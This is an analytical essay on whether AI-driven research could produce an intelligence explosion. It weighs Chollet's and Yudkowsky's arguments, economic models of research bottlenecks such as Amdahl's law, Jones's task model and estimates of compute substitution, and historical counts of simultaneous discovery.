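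Another of Yudkowsky's examples is Kasparov against the World, a single chess game that Kasparov won against thousands of people, who coordinated their moves in an online forum and were led by four chess masters. Yudkowsky infers that human brains combine inefficiently, because speech is a slow connection between them, and that a machine wouldn't need a thousand times the processing power of one brain to outdo a thousand people. The game supports the idea that a better mind can beat a larger number of minds. But Kasparov had grown up with the same chess culture as his opponents, so the game can't show what a mind could do without one. Choosing a chess move is also hard to divide among thousands of people, whereas different laboratories can work on different parts of a scientific problem.

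Yudkowsky's remarks about copying are a better reply to Chollet. Every human child starts from scratch and spends decades learning what others already know, while one AI system could copy its knowledge to the next and connect directly to its own tools. A large population of such systems could form something like a civilisation. The fact that no individual human could build an AI alone would then be weak evidence about what the population could do.

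The most extreme sentence in Chollet's essay is "Our brains themselves were never a significant bottleneck in the AI-design process." Yudkowsky answers with a thought experiment in which AI researchers think 1,000 times as fast, inside a simulated world that has computers but allows no new experiments in physics or biology. He guesses that progress might go 50 times as fast. If only the computers were sped up 1,000 times, he guesses that progress would go at most 5 times as fast.

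These numbers are intuitions. If thinking and waiting are separate parts of a project, as in the earlier twelve-month example, a fiftyfold gain means that waiting takes only about 2% of the time today. That is hard to reconcile with the guess about computers, because a full fivefold gain from faster computers would mean that computing takes about 80% of the time, which leaves far less than 98% for thinking. The guesses fit together better if researchers can partly replace computing with thought, and Yudkowsky expects the sped-up researchers to run smaller experiments. For example, both guesses follow if progress is proportional to researchers' speed to the power 0.57, times computing speed to the power 0.23, a formula with no ceiling. So Yudkowsky's estimate assumes a good deal of substitution, which is where Whitfill and Wu's two economic models differed.

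*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports some evidence from a real company. Anthropic commissioned an estimate from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR found that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved in one year by as much as would previously have taken two, and attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI help with writing code. On that estimate, AI help alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old one. METR called the estimate substantially uncertain, and Anthropic redacted the most useful evidence behind it. But if the supply of mental work had never been a significant bottleneck, adding more should have made almost no difference. Since the help was largely programming, the estimate does not show what effect minds better than the best researchers would have.

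### New bottlenecks and the pace of science

Chollet's fifth premise comes from the history of science, which he considers the closest thing we have to a self-improving AI. Scientists use the products of science, such as the internet, to do more science. Yet he argues that physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950. In another clip, the AI Podcast's *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, he says the resources science consumes grow exponentially while its results grow linearly. Newcomers have more to learn before they can contribute, and the remaining experiments need increasingly expensive equipment.

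Yudkowsky replies that world GDP disproves the claim that self-improving systems can't grow exponentially in practice. Economies hit bottlenecks all the time, but people find ways around them, which is why growth didn't stop in the year 1200 for lack of wheat. This is a valid counterexample, but exponential growth can be slow. An economy that grows by 3% a year takes about 23 years to double, and an intelligence explosion would have to be far faster than that. Yudkowsky broadly accepts that recent scientific progress has been linear. He blames human bureaucracy, which he wouldn't expect to slow a single unified AI, but he offers no evidence for either belief.

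Steady progress despite rising effort doesn't clearly support Chollet anyway. Problems may get harder as a field advances, so that it takes ever more scientists just to maintain the pace. If so, science would slow down without the added scientists, and the number of minds working on it is one of the things that determine its speed.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak takes a middle position on the blog Windows on Theory. He agrees with Chollet that intelligence alone rarely explains an individual's influence on history, and mentions the sad story of William James Sidis, an American child prodigy. But he thinks science has been accelerating because it improves its own tools. Computer simulations help physicists, for instance, and quantum physics helps engineers build new computers. He also thinks simulating average humans would speed up discovery if there were more of them and they ran faster.

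Barak therefore expects large returns from more and faster minds, and puts less weight on individual genius. But he predicts that the acceleration will come from better tools, not from simulated people. He and Chollet both judge the overall pace of science from a few examples, and they reach opposite conclusions.

### Tools or intelligence?

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang made a similar case for tools in *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter* (The New Yorker, 2021). He writes that people are no more intelligent than they used to be, but have inventions such as double-entry bookkeeping and Cartesian coordinates, which help them to invent more powerful tools (quoted by the Choe Lab, 2021). In his view, self-improvement therefore happens to civilisation as a whole, not to individuals. The Mac Observer's *The Singularity* quotes him doubting how far anyone can optimise a system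 for situations it has never encountered. Chiang accepts that some improvement is possible, but thinks an intelligence explosion implies essentially no limit to it.

But an intelligence explosion could still happen if the limit were far above the human level. Chiang's history of tools also doesn't show whether better brains would speed up progress. If people's brains stayed the same while their tools improved, the history shows only that better tools are enough for some progress.

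Narayanan and Kapoor make much the same inference in the essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that what matters about AI is power, the ability to change one's environment, and that humans owe their power to technology. Modern people are biologically similar to their distant ancestors but would seem superintelligent beside them. Narayanan and Kapoor also see no useful sense in which AI could be more intelligent than people who work with AI. They expect few real-world tasks to resemble chess, where machines far outperform humans. They think trained humans are already close to the best possible performance at forecasting elections and at persuading people to act against their own interests.

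The AI Futures Project answers doubts about measuring intelligence with a parody, a 2017 paper by Garfinkel and colleagues called *On the Impossibility of Super-Sized Machines*. There may be no good answer to whether a snake forty feet long and six inches wide is larger than a human, but a jumbo jet is certainly larger than a human. Similarly, an AI could be so far ahead of people in intelligence that the choice of scale wouldn't matter.

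*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophical paper that rejects a single scale of intelligence, warns that even a very capable AI may fail at tasks that look easy, and that an excellent score on an IQ test doesn't guarantee ability at anything else. Neither point rules out an intelligence explosion, which requires AI to be much better than people at designing AI, but not at everything.

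The AI Futures Project also sees no reason why performance should be limited to the human level. Someone looking for the best possible forecasters in 1980 would have named professional pundits. Since then, researchers have identified "superforecasters" who do better, and others have improved on individuals by combining many forecasts. The earlier records clearly weren't the limit, though the AI Futures Project concedes that forecasting may not have much room left to improve. Some of these gains came from better methods, which fits well with Narayanan and Kapoor's view of human power.

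Whether AI counts as a mind or as a tool makes little difference to the speed of discovery. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that in chess a human partner can hardly do better than defer to the machine. If scientists ended up in the same position, discoveries would come just as quickly even if we described them as human achievements made with a tool. Narayanan and Kapoor don't rule out self-improvement in AI methods, or even unbounded speed-ups, though they consider a gradual increase in automation more likely. Their main argument is that the effects on the rest of the world would be slow. They have kept this framework since, and announced in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that they were expanding it into a book.

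### Chollet since 2017

Chollet has changed his account of intelligence more than his conclusion. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) called for a way to define and evaluate intelligence that would allow AI systems to be compared with each other and with humans. This fits awkwardly with his earlier claim that general intelligence does not exist, since comparing two things requires something they share. In a later post, he describes intelligence as a "conversion ratio" with an upper bound. He says raising it is more like making a ball rounder than making a tower taller, because once the ball is nearly round, further improvement hardly matters. Towell quotes and disputes this post in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*.

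Chollet thinks human intelligence is already close to the bound, as Towell reads him. If people got 80% of the possible learning out of their experience, a perfect learner would do only 25% better. But nobody has measured that percentage, and the bound would limit only how much a mind learns from a given amount of experience. A mind could still run 100 times as fast, or exist in a million copies. Chollet answers that people can get most of the machines' other advantages, such as memory and speed, from external tools. A notebook helps with memory, but it doesn't make a person think 100 times as fast.

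Towell uses the "no free lunch" theorem against Chollet. If every method suits some problems better than others, humans are close to optimal only for the kinds of problem evolution prepared them for. Towell argues that people can consider only about seven things at once, so they struggle with problems like protein folding, where thousands of parts interact. A notebook can store 500 variables, but its owner still has to think about them a few at a time. Chollet could reply that AlphaFold is one of the external tools he has in mind. That would be consistent with his claim about human intelligence, but it would also mean that a better information processor had removed a bottleneck in biology.

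Chollet has since founded a research lab, Ndea. According to The Decoder, it aims to accelerate scientific progress by building AI that can handle new problems with little extra training and improve through experience. This goal suggests he thinks better problem-solvers can make a real difference to science. That is consistent with his 2017 essay, which predicted that AI would contribute to civilisation as earlier tools had done, and it doesn't commit him to expecting an intelligence explosion. If problems keep getting harder, as he believes, even a very successful Ndea might only keep science moving at its present pace.

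## Economic models of research with bottlenecks

Neither Kelly nor Chollet measured how much of research is thinking and how much is waiting, but economic models can show what would follow from different answers. The simplest model comes from computer engineering. Amdahl (1967), an engineer at IBM, argued that using many processors would speed up computers less than hoped. About 40% of the instructions that computers executed were housekeeping, such as managing data, and these apparently had to run one after another. He thought designers might halve that share but were very unlikely to cut it by two-thirds. Even with such reductions, and with extra processors doing all the other work instantly, a computer would be only five to seven times as fast.

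Engineers now express this as Amdahl's law. If a fraction *s* of a job can't go any faster and the rest goes *N* times as fast, the whole job speeds up by

1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*N*)

The speed-up stays below 1/*s* however large *N* becomes. In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, Duraisamy applies the law to different fields. Perhaps 90% of what slows pure mathematics is thinking and routine work that AI could take over, which limits the speed-up to 10 times. In commercial aviation the share may be 30%, which limits it to about 1.4 times. These shares are guesses, and small errors matter a lot when *s* is small. If the share for mathematics were 99% instead of 90%, the limit would be 100 times.

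Amdahl's law also assumes that the size of the job is fixed. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (Gustafson, 1988) reports speed-ups of more than 1,000 for three physics programs on a machine with 1,024 processors. Between 0.4% and 0.8% of the work was serial, so Amdahl's formula predicts speed-ups of only about 110 to 200. Gustafson's explanation was that people use a bigger computer to run a more detailed version of the problem, rather than to run the old version faster, and the serial part hardly grows.

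Amdahl's law therefore limits how soon a particular job can finish, but not how much work people can do in a given time. Both matter in science. A patient who needs a specific drug has to wait for every step of its development, but a biologist with better ideas could learn more from each slow experiment.

### Research as many complementary tasks

Amdahl's law leaves out two things that matter in research. Laboratories can move money from tasks that have become cheap to tasks that are still expensive, and AI can take over people's tasks as well as improve the ones that machines already do. Jones includes both in his 2025 model, which starts from this equation:

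Ż = ζ Z^φ [ ∫₀¹ r(j)^θ dj ]^(1/θ), where θ < 0

Z is whatever the researchers want to improve, such as the efficiency of solar cells or survival after a heart attack, and Ż is how fast it improves. In the model, research consists of many tasks, numbered from 0 to 1, and r(j) is how much of task *j* gets done. The bracketed term, including its exponent, is an average over all the tasks. The constant ζ sets the scale, and φ determines whether progress makes further progress easier or harder.

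The automation share, γ, is the fraction of tasks that machines can do. Machines here include microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI. The output of a machine task is the machine's productivity multiplied by the amount of machinery, and the output of a human task is a person's productivity multiplied by the amount of labour. A laboratory with a fixed budget divides it among the tasks to make progress as fast as possible.

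The bottleneck parameter, θ, determines the kind of average. Suppose a project has two equally important tasks, each with an output of 1, and a new machine raises the output of one.

| θ | Kind of average | Result if one output rises to 100 | Result if it rises without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arithmetic | 50.5 | No limit |
| 0 | Geometric | 10 | No limit |
| −1 | Harmonic | 1.98 | 2 |
| −∞ | Minimum | 1 | 1 |

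The lower θ is, the more the result depends on the worst task. When θ is −1, raising productivity on half of the project to infinity only doubles the result, as in Amdahl's law.

Jones thinks θ is near −1 in much of research. His most direct evidence is a 2019 study in which he and Mohammad Ahmadpoor fitted a similar equation to hundreds of scientific and technological fields. They found θ to be negative in every field and about −1 in the median one. But the study relied on differences between researchers, not between their machines, so its estimates may not apply to a team that lacks equipment such as a microscope.

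Jones also argues from experience. Inverting a large matrix by hand would take him a lifetime, and his computer does it in a minute, yet economics hasn't advanced at anything like that rate. Telescopes and spectrometers outperform human senses by similar margins, and they haven't led to explosive progress either. This is good evidence that perfecting one task isn't enough, but weaker evidence about the value of θ, because problems may have become harder while the tools improved, which would hide part of the gain.

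### How much infinitely good machines would add

Labour takes about two-thirds of research spending in American and OECD statistics, so Jones mostly assigns the remaining third to machines. In his model with θ at −1, if AI makes some tasks infinitely productive and doesn't improve the rest, the rate of progress is multiplied by 1/*u*², where *u* is the share of spending on the unimproved tasks.

| What becomes infinitely productive | Share of spending on the rest (*u*) | Rate of progress |
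|---|---|---|
| Half of the tasks machines do now | 5/6 | 1.44 times |
| All the tasks machines do now | 2/3 | 2.25 times |
| Those, and 25% of human tasks | 1/2 | 4 times |
| Those, and 90% of human tasks | 1/15 | 225 times |

The share of research tasks that machines take over matters much more than the quality of the machines. To make progress ten times as fast, which is Jones's threshold for "transformative" AI, machines must take over about half of what human researchers now do, however intelligent the machines are. They would have to become about 100 times as productive as today's machines if they took over 60% of human tasks, but only about 10 times as productive if they took over 80%. So if more than half of researchers' tasks can't be done on a computer, Amodei's country of geniuses would fall short of a tenfold gain.

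Automation isn't enough by itself either. Suppose machines now do half of all research tasks and account for a third of research spending. If they took over the other half without improving, progress would be only 2.25 times as fast.

The figure of 225 needs more caution than the others because it assumes that every machine, including telescopes and particle accelerators, becomes infinitely productive. If AI perfected only half of the machine tasks along with 90% of the human ones, the remaining tasks would account for 1/6 + 1/15, or 7/30, of spending, and the same rule would give a gain of about 18 times. Most of the difference between 18 and 225 comes from equipment, which Kelly said physicists would run short of.

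### Thirty-six times or six

Jones doesn't work out the case closest to Kelly's argument, but it follows from his equations. Suppose AI makes everything in research free except instruments and materials, which take one-sixth of spending. With θ still at −1, making everything else unlimited raises the harmonic average, and with it the rate of progress, to six times what it was, as in Amdahl's law. The laboratory can then spend its whole budget on instruments and materials, so it buys six times as much of them and progress becomes six times as fast again, for a total gain of 36 times.

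If the laboratory can't buy more equipment, the second step never happens and the gain stops at six. The supply of some equipment, such as colliders, may be fixed for years. If every laboratory tried to buy the same specialised microscopes at once, the price might rise instead of the number sold. Jones assumes that purchases don't affect prices, which is reasonable for one laboratory, or for research as a whole when it hires from a much larger economy, but less so for equipment that only researchers buy.

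The figure of 36 also fails when waiting time is the limit. A lab can buy six times as many incubators, but the cells in them grow no faster. The extra incubators help with independent experiments but do little for serial ones.

Even a sixfold speed-up may be too high an estimate in that case, because it is based on the laboratory's spending, and waiting often costs little. If growing cells takes a sixth of a project's money but half of its time, instant thinking would at most double the project's speed. Estimates based on a field's budget may therefore overstate how much AI could speed it up. AI could still do better than this by making experiments shorter or less necessary, as Amodei expects, but that would change the list of tasks, which Jones's equation holds fixed.

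The results also depend heavily on θ. In the same example, a θ of −1/2 would give a 216-fold gain with more instruments and a 36-fold gain without them. At −2, the gains would be about 15-fold and 2.4-fold. Tasks are complements at all of these values of θ, so evidence that bottlenecks exist is far from enough to show whether the gains would be revolutionary or modest.

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, instead multiply the productivities of four stages of research: generating questions, generating ideas, generating designs, and testing. In their main example, a team is looking for a drug molecule that binds to a faulty protein. If one in 1,000 of the molecules it tests works, the team needs about 1,000 tests per success. If AI raises the success rate to one in ten, it needs about ten. Because the productivities are multiplied, a hundredfold gain at one stage raises overall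 productivity a hundredfold, whereas the overall gain would be much smaller with a harmonic average.

But a success rate can't exceed 100%, so better designs could raise it by at most another factor of ten. After that, discoveries per scientist would depend on the other stages, including how many tests each scientist can carry out. Agrawal and his co-authors expect clinical trials to become a bottleneck at that point. They also expect human judgment to remain essential for about ten years, especially where data are scarce, but they assume this rather than derive it from the model. If AI acquired that judgment sooner, their case for keeping people involved would weaken, but tests would still be needed.

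### From faster research to a richer economy

Faster research wouldn't speed up the economy by the same amount. Jones calls this a double bottleneck because slow tasks hold back each field of research, and the slowest fields then hold back the economy. If AI cured cancer but not dementia or heart disease, people would live longer, but not enormously longer.

Charles Jones makes the same point about "weak links" in *AI and Our Economic Future*. People have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but aren't 100 million times as productive. Agrawal and his co-authors report Jones's calculation that infinite automation of all cognitive labour, which accounts for about a third of GDP, would raise output by only 50%. This is Amdahl's law again, since 1/(1 − 1/3) is 1.5. The calculation measures how much the economy produces with existing ideas, so it doesn't limit how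 fast new ideas could arrive.

A low ceiling can still allow a large effect. Benjamin Jones considers what would happen if AI raised productivity growth from 1.8% to 2.6% a year, almost exactly the 1.44-fold gain at the top of his table of cases. After 150 years, people would be about 50 times as rich as today, compared with about 15 times at the old rate. But growth would have to stay that high the whole time, and it might not if research keeps getting harder.

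### Are ideas getting harder to find?

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) treat long-run growth as the number of researchers multiplied by their productivity. Across a range of industries, products and firms, they found that research effort rose substantially while productivity fell sharply. Their best-known example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. According to MIT Sloan's summary, the number of researchers working on maize, soybean, wheat and cotton yields rose by a factor of 3 to 25 from 1960 to 2015, while yields grew at a fairly steady rate. In a passage quoted by EdCentral, they calculate that the United States must double its research effort every 13 years to keep income per person growing at a constant rate.

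These figures are equally consistent with Chollet's argument that ever more effort yields only steady progress and with the opposing argument that progress would have slowed without the added researchers. If the chip industry had kept its research effort at the level of the early 1970s, a doubling that now takes two years would take about 36 years.

Both arguments assume that the extra researchers were useful. The figures would look the same if ideas were no harder to find and the extra researchers had contributed nothing. It seems unlikely that chip companies would have kept paying useless researchers for decades, but the totals alone can't rule this out. The totals also don't separate the contribution of researchers from that of equipment. Bloom and his co-authors attribute Moore's law to a massive increase in "resources", and a growing research budget pays for laboratories as well as people.

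The choice of measure is also open to dispute, and the OECD considers it central to the debate over the paper. The paper measures productivity as the percentage improvement per researcher. Agrawal and his co-authors use this measure themselves, but note that by a more natural one, ideas about chips have become easier to find. If a chip once had 1,000 transistors and now has a billion, doubling that number used to add 1,000 transistors and now adds a billion. Even with 18 times as many researchers, each one adds about 55,000 times as many transistors as before.

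For forecasting AI's effects, it is more useful to ask how quickly rising difficulty would offset a sudden increase in research effort. If chip density doubled about 22 times while the effort per doubling rose eighteenfold, each doubling took about 14% more effort than the last. Suppose AI then multiplied research effort by 1,000 and kept it at that level. The first doubling, which used to take two years, would take less than a day. But the work would keep getting harder, and after ten years each doubling would again take well over a year. The thousandfold increase in effort would produce about 50 doublings in the decade instead of five, a tenfold increase in progress.

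Chips could not shrink that far, and a factory could not test a new design in a day. But the calculation applies to any field that gets harder at the same rate, and explains why Jones expects a surge in AI to have larger effects at first than later. The calculation assumes that research effort stops growing after the initial jump, whereas in an intelligence explosion each discovery would add to the effort available for the next.

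### Computing power as the laboratory of AI research

Forethought's reply to the bottleneck argument centers on this feedback. Research on AI software requires computing power rather than laboratories. If AI systems did the research, each better algorithm would let the same chips run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, which could then look for the next algorithm.

The counter-argument is that computing power is itself a bottleneck. Researchers find better algorithms partly by training models and seeing which ones do best, and a fixed stock of chips limits how many they can train. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five researchers from leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 digital copies replaced each employee, all thinking 30 times as fast as a human, which would multiply the company's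 mental work by 900. The main conclusion was that computing power for experiments would probably limit progress. The researchers know the work well, but none of them has seen a laboratory where mental work increased that much without any more chips.

Whitfill and Wu work out how much depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Labour and computing power are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. Jones's θ of −1 corresponds to a σ of one-half.

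As in Jones's model, each proportional improvement is harder to find than the last when φ is below 1. Another parameter, λ, is at most 1 and accounts for the waste when many researchers work at once. If labour and computing power are substitutes, software progress can explode when φ + λ is greater than 1, because each improvement then adds enough AI labour to outpace the rising difficulty. If they are complements, an explosion requires φ alone to be greater than 1. But then progress would explode even with a fixed number of human researchers, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. With φ at 0.5 and λ at 0.7, for example, progress would explode if the inputs were substitutes but not if they were complements.

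They estimated σ at 2.58 when they measured the input as raw computing power, and at −0.10 when they counted experiments close to the size of the largest models. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. The estimates differ because computing power became much cheaper compared with wages, while the price of a single large experiment rose faster than wages as the models grew.

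Both estimates use only 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had very little information on how much computing power went to research. They relied on one news report, which said that OpenAI spent a third as much on computing for research as on computing for training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. This in effect assumes that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, and the second estimate depends on that number. They warn that the second estimate in particular could be badly wrong.

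Davidson finds one argument against a hard computing bottleneck compelling. The ratio of labour to computing power in AI research has already changed by several orders of magnitude, and neither has become a hard limit. In the discussion of his note on Forethought's research, a commenter replies that the relative price of the two also changed by orders of magnitude, so companies would have bought far more computing power per researcher even if labour and computing power were fairly strong complements. The past change in the ratio is therefore poor evidence about a future in which AI labour grows very quickly and the number of chips stays fixed.

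Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* adds that a laboratory may be unable to use all the labour and computing power it has, because someone must divide the work, coordinate it and combine the results. In the past, methods for doing this improved fast enough that a shortage of people or equipment usually limited research more. If automation made AI researchers abundant within months, coordination could become the bottleneck. A low λ in Whitfill and Wu's equation would represent this. If λ were one-half, 900 times as much research effort would make progress only 30 times faster, even with plenty of chips.

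AI systems might work out how to improve coordination themselves, but more chips have to come from a factory. METR estimated that AI help had raised Anthropic's pace to about 1.8 times what it was before. That is below even the lowest ceiling Davidson considered, so we can't tell from it which limit will come first.

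## Counts of simultaneous discovery

Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz each invented calculus, and Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace each arrived at evolution by natural selection. Historians call such discoveries multiples, and those with only one discoverer singletons. If Newton had died in childhood, mathematicians would still have had calculus from Leibniz. Sociologists have concluded more broadly that once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough people care about a problem, somebody will solve it, and it hardly matters who. Chollet's claim that brains were never the bottleneck may seem to follow, since a better mind would still have to wait for those conditions.

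In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 multiples in *Are Inventions Inevitable?* Another sociologist, Robert Merton, had collected about 260 by the early 1960s. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), Merton notes that the theory of multiple discovery is itself a multiple, since people had been rediscovering it for at least a century and a half. He had argued in a 1961 paper that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples" (quoted in the University of Turku's *Classics in Historiography of Science*). One of his examples was Henry Cavendish, who left many discoveries unpublished. Other scientists later made them again.

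These lists can't show how common multiples are, because their compilers left out discoveries made only once. It is also unclear what Ogburn and Thomas meant by "the same discovery". Michaël Bikard, who studies innovation, writes on INSEAD Knowledge that critics harshly attacked their list for this ambiguity.

### How common are multiples?

To estimate the rate of simultaneous discovery, researchers must start with a whole set of discoveries and look for duplicates. Matt Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* gathers several such estimates, including a survey by Hagstrom, a study of proteins by Hill and Stein, and a study of new technical words by Painter and colleagues. Brian Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025) covers famous inventions.

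| Source | Starting set | What counted as a multiple | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hagstrom | Current projects of 1,947 academics in 1966 | Someone else had already published the result | 1.2% so far, perhaps 2.5% by the end |
| Hill and Stein | Protein structures, 1999–2017 | Separate teams were working on closely related proteins | 2.9% |
| Painter and colleagues | 3,488 new terms in evolutionary medicine | Two or more papers introduced the term in the same year | 5.6% |
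| US patent disputes | 6.3 million successful applications | The patent office had to rule on who invented first | 0.02% |
| Potter | About 190 major inventions, 1800–1970 | Two or more inventors succeeded or nearly did | 38% |

Even a small risk of being beaten to a result on each project adds up over a career. In Hagstrom's survey, 63% of respondents said this had happened to them at least once, which is about what a 2.5% risk per project would produce over 40 projects. The figure for new terms is probably too high, since one author could introduce the same term in two papers.

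Bikard searched the biomedical literature for pairs of papers that later authors often cite together inside the same brackets. He found 10,927 pairs, many of them printed back to back in the same journal. That is a tiny number in a database of 29.3 million papers, but the method can only detect papers with at least five citations, so it is better for finding simultaneous discoveries than for counting them.

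Potter started with Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions and looked for rival inventors of each. He counted anyone who had described a mechanism that could plausibly work, made a serious attempt, or succeeded or come close. Julius Lilienfeld, for instance, applied for a patent on a kind of transistor in 1926, though he almost certainly couldn't have built one with the materials of the time. Of the 190 inventions, 105 had a rival of some kind and 72 had a successful or nearly successful one. Seven men in four countries discovered stainless steel without knowing of one another. Potter tried to exclude copying, so he left out Thomas Hancock's vulcanised rubber because Hancock had first examined a sample of Charles Goodyear's. However, Potter often had to trust historians about who knew what.

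Importance probably explains most of the gap between 3% and 38%. Important problems attract more people, and Potter looked only at inventions that changed history. Hill and Stein found the same pattern on a smaller scale. Papers on proteins with more than one discoverer received 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the others.

Clancy uses the rates to estimate what would happen if a discoverer dropped an idea. If someone else has a 2–3% chance of publishing it each year, there is a 54–67% chance that nobody will do so within twenty years. For an important idea with a 10% chance each year, the figure falls to 12%. Major discoveries therefore seem fairly safe from the loss of any one person, unlike ordinary ones. Clancy worries most about important ideas that don't look important beforehand. Potter's list contains some of these, such as electrical induction, and its overall rate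 is still high. Clancy admits this is only weak evidence, because he hasn't calculated a separate rate for them.

Simultaneous discoveries seem to be rarer in AI research than in physics. Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025), in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, represent each paper partly by the later work that builds on it. Two papers with nearly the same successors therefore look similar, and are probably versions of one discovery. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) applies the method to ICLR, a leading AI conference. Of 483,809 similar pairs, 162 passed the filters, and only four of those were on the same topic. This is probably because AI researchers post their results online immediately, so a rival who reads the first result will cite it instead of reaching it independently. The rate of simultaneous discovery therefore depends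 on how quickly results spread, as well as on how many people could have made the discovery.

Publication also makes multiples look more simultaneous. It usually ends the search, so only people who were already close to a discovery can make it independently. According to Writing for Your Life's *A collection of existing parts*, most of the cases that Ogburn and Thomas listed fell within the same decade. But Newton had his calculus about ten years before Leibniz, and Darwin thought of natural selection about twenty years before Wallace did. Both discoveries became multiples because the first discoverer hadn't published. Close dates are therefore weaker evidence than they seem that the time was ripe for a discovery.

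### How chance produces multiples

In 1963 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price proposed that chance could explain the multiples. Suppose there are 1,000 possible discoveries, and scientists make 1,000 successful attempts, each of which lands on one of the discoveries at random. There is one success per discovery on average, but some discoveries will get several and others none. If the average is μ, the probability that a discovery gets exactly *k* successes is approximately

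P(*k*) = μ^*k* e^(−μ) / *k*!

This is the Poisson distribution. When μ is 1, the probabilities of no successes and of one success are both 1/e, or about 37%. So scientists miss about 368 of the discoveries, make 368 once, and make the other 264 more than once.

No discovery in this model is inevitable, since each has a 37% chance of being missed. Yet multiples are common, and about 632 of the 1,000 successes are on discoveries that somebody else also made. Nearly two-thirds of the successful scientists were therefore dispensable, because someone else would have made their discovery without them.

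The psychologist Dean Simonton tested the model on the old lists and reports in *Select Publication Abstracts* that the Poisson distribution predicted almost all the variation in how many discoverers each multiple had. He concluded that a large share of possible discoveries fail completely, and that luck matters so much that neither genius nor social conditions alone can explain scientific progress. In a second study, of 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors, chance again explained the data best, followed by the spirit of the times.

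Larger datasets fit the Poisson model less well. *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) examined four datasets: Merton's cases, 1,434 cases that Simonton later collected, protein structures, and influential papers that had displaced the same earlier paper. In all four, more discoveries had many discoverers than a Poisson distribution predicts. The paper still concludes, as Merton did, that breakthroughs are inevitable under the right conditions.

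That doesn't follow from their result. The simplest explanation for the excess is that some discoveries are much easier or more popular than others, which would leave more of the others unmade. Suppose the average is still one success per discovery, but half of the discoveries average 1.9 and the other half 0.1. Scientists would then make about 29% of them more than once, up from 26%, and miss about 53%, up from 37%. The figures for missed discoveries are extrapolations, because nobody can count discoveries that were never made. Different chance models can fit the known multiples equally well but imply different numbers of missed discoveries.

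If the simple model is roughly right, the rate of multiples also indicates how much more research would find.

| Successes per possible discovery | Missed | Made once | Made more than once | Multiples as a share of discoveries made | Discoveries if successes double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 94% | 6% | 0.2% | 3% | 1.94 times as many |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% | 42% | 1.37 times as many |
| 2 | 14% | 27% | 59% | 69% | 1.14 times as many |

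The 2.9% rate for proteins implies about 0.06 successes per possible discovery, so twice as many successful attempts would yield nearly twice as many discoveries. Potter's 38% implies about 0.9 successes per possible discovery, so doubling them would yield about 41% more discoveries. These figures are rough at best, because researchers don't choose problems at random, and a low rate of multiples may only mean that they are good at avoiding problems that others are working on.

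A more serious difficulty for the bottleneck question is that the model treats capable people, data, equipment and time as one input, though a successful attempt needs all of them. Twice as many biologists wouldn't solve twice as many protein structures if they all had to share the same X-ray machines. Counts of multiples can suggest that there is plenty left to find, but they can't show which input is holding researchers back.

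### Replaceable people and scarce ability

Ability could have been scarce even though no individual was indispensable. In an air force with 100 planes and 40 pilots, pilots are the bottleneck, but losing any one pilot hardly matters.

The same is true of a race to make a discovery. Suppose 100 people could make it, and each would need 200 years on average working alone. If their chances are independent and stay the same from year to year, the first success will come after about two years on average. Losing any one of the 100 would delay it by about a week. There is also a 39% chance that a second person will succeed within a year of the first, so multiples would be common. But losing 90 of them would delay the discovery by 18 years, and adding another 100 would bring it forward by a year.

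Merton saw this limit to his own theory. He wrote that a discovery is inevitable only under certain conditions, which nobody has properly identified because historians know who succeeded but usually not how many others tried and failed. Nobody knows how many scientists, of what competence, must work on a problem to make a solution likely. He warned that if funders cut "wasteful duplication" by paying only one team per problem, a discovery might not happen for a long time.

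He also considered a scientific genius "the functional equivalent of a considerable array of other scientists", because it would take many people to rediscover everything that one genius found. If so, a better mind does the work of many ordinary ones, which is close to what Amodei expects of AI.

The people who share a famous discovery are usually all highly able. Leibniz could replace Newton because he was one of the best mathematicians in Europe, and his example doesn't suggest that a hundred average mathematicians would have done as well. To show that ability was plentiful, a historian would need cases in which people of ordinary talent regularly made the same discoveries as the most gifted, and just as soon. Lists of simultaneous discoveries rarely include information about the discoverers' talent.

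Events just before some of the multiples give the critics better support. Potter observes that once people began to understand electricity, many of them thought of using it to send signals, produce motion or make light. Alessandro Volta's battery of 1800 soon led to several proposals for an electric telegraph. There were clever people before 1800, but they had no battery, and its invention is a more likely explanation for the timing than a sudden increase in talent.

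But sometimes the missing input was an idea. Newton and Leibniz relied on the coordinate geometry that René Descartes and Pierre de Fermat had developed a few decades earlier, which required no new instrument or experiment. When a discovery depends on earlier ideas, better minds might have produced those ideas sooner too. Counting the discoverers of calculus doesn't help decide between these explanations, because the count would be two either way.

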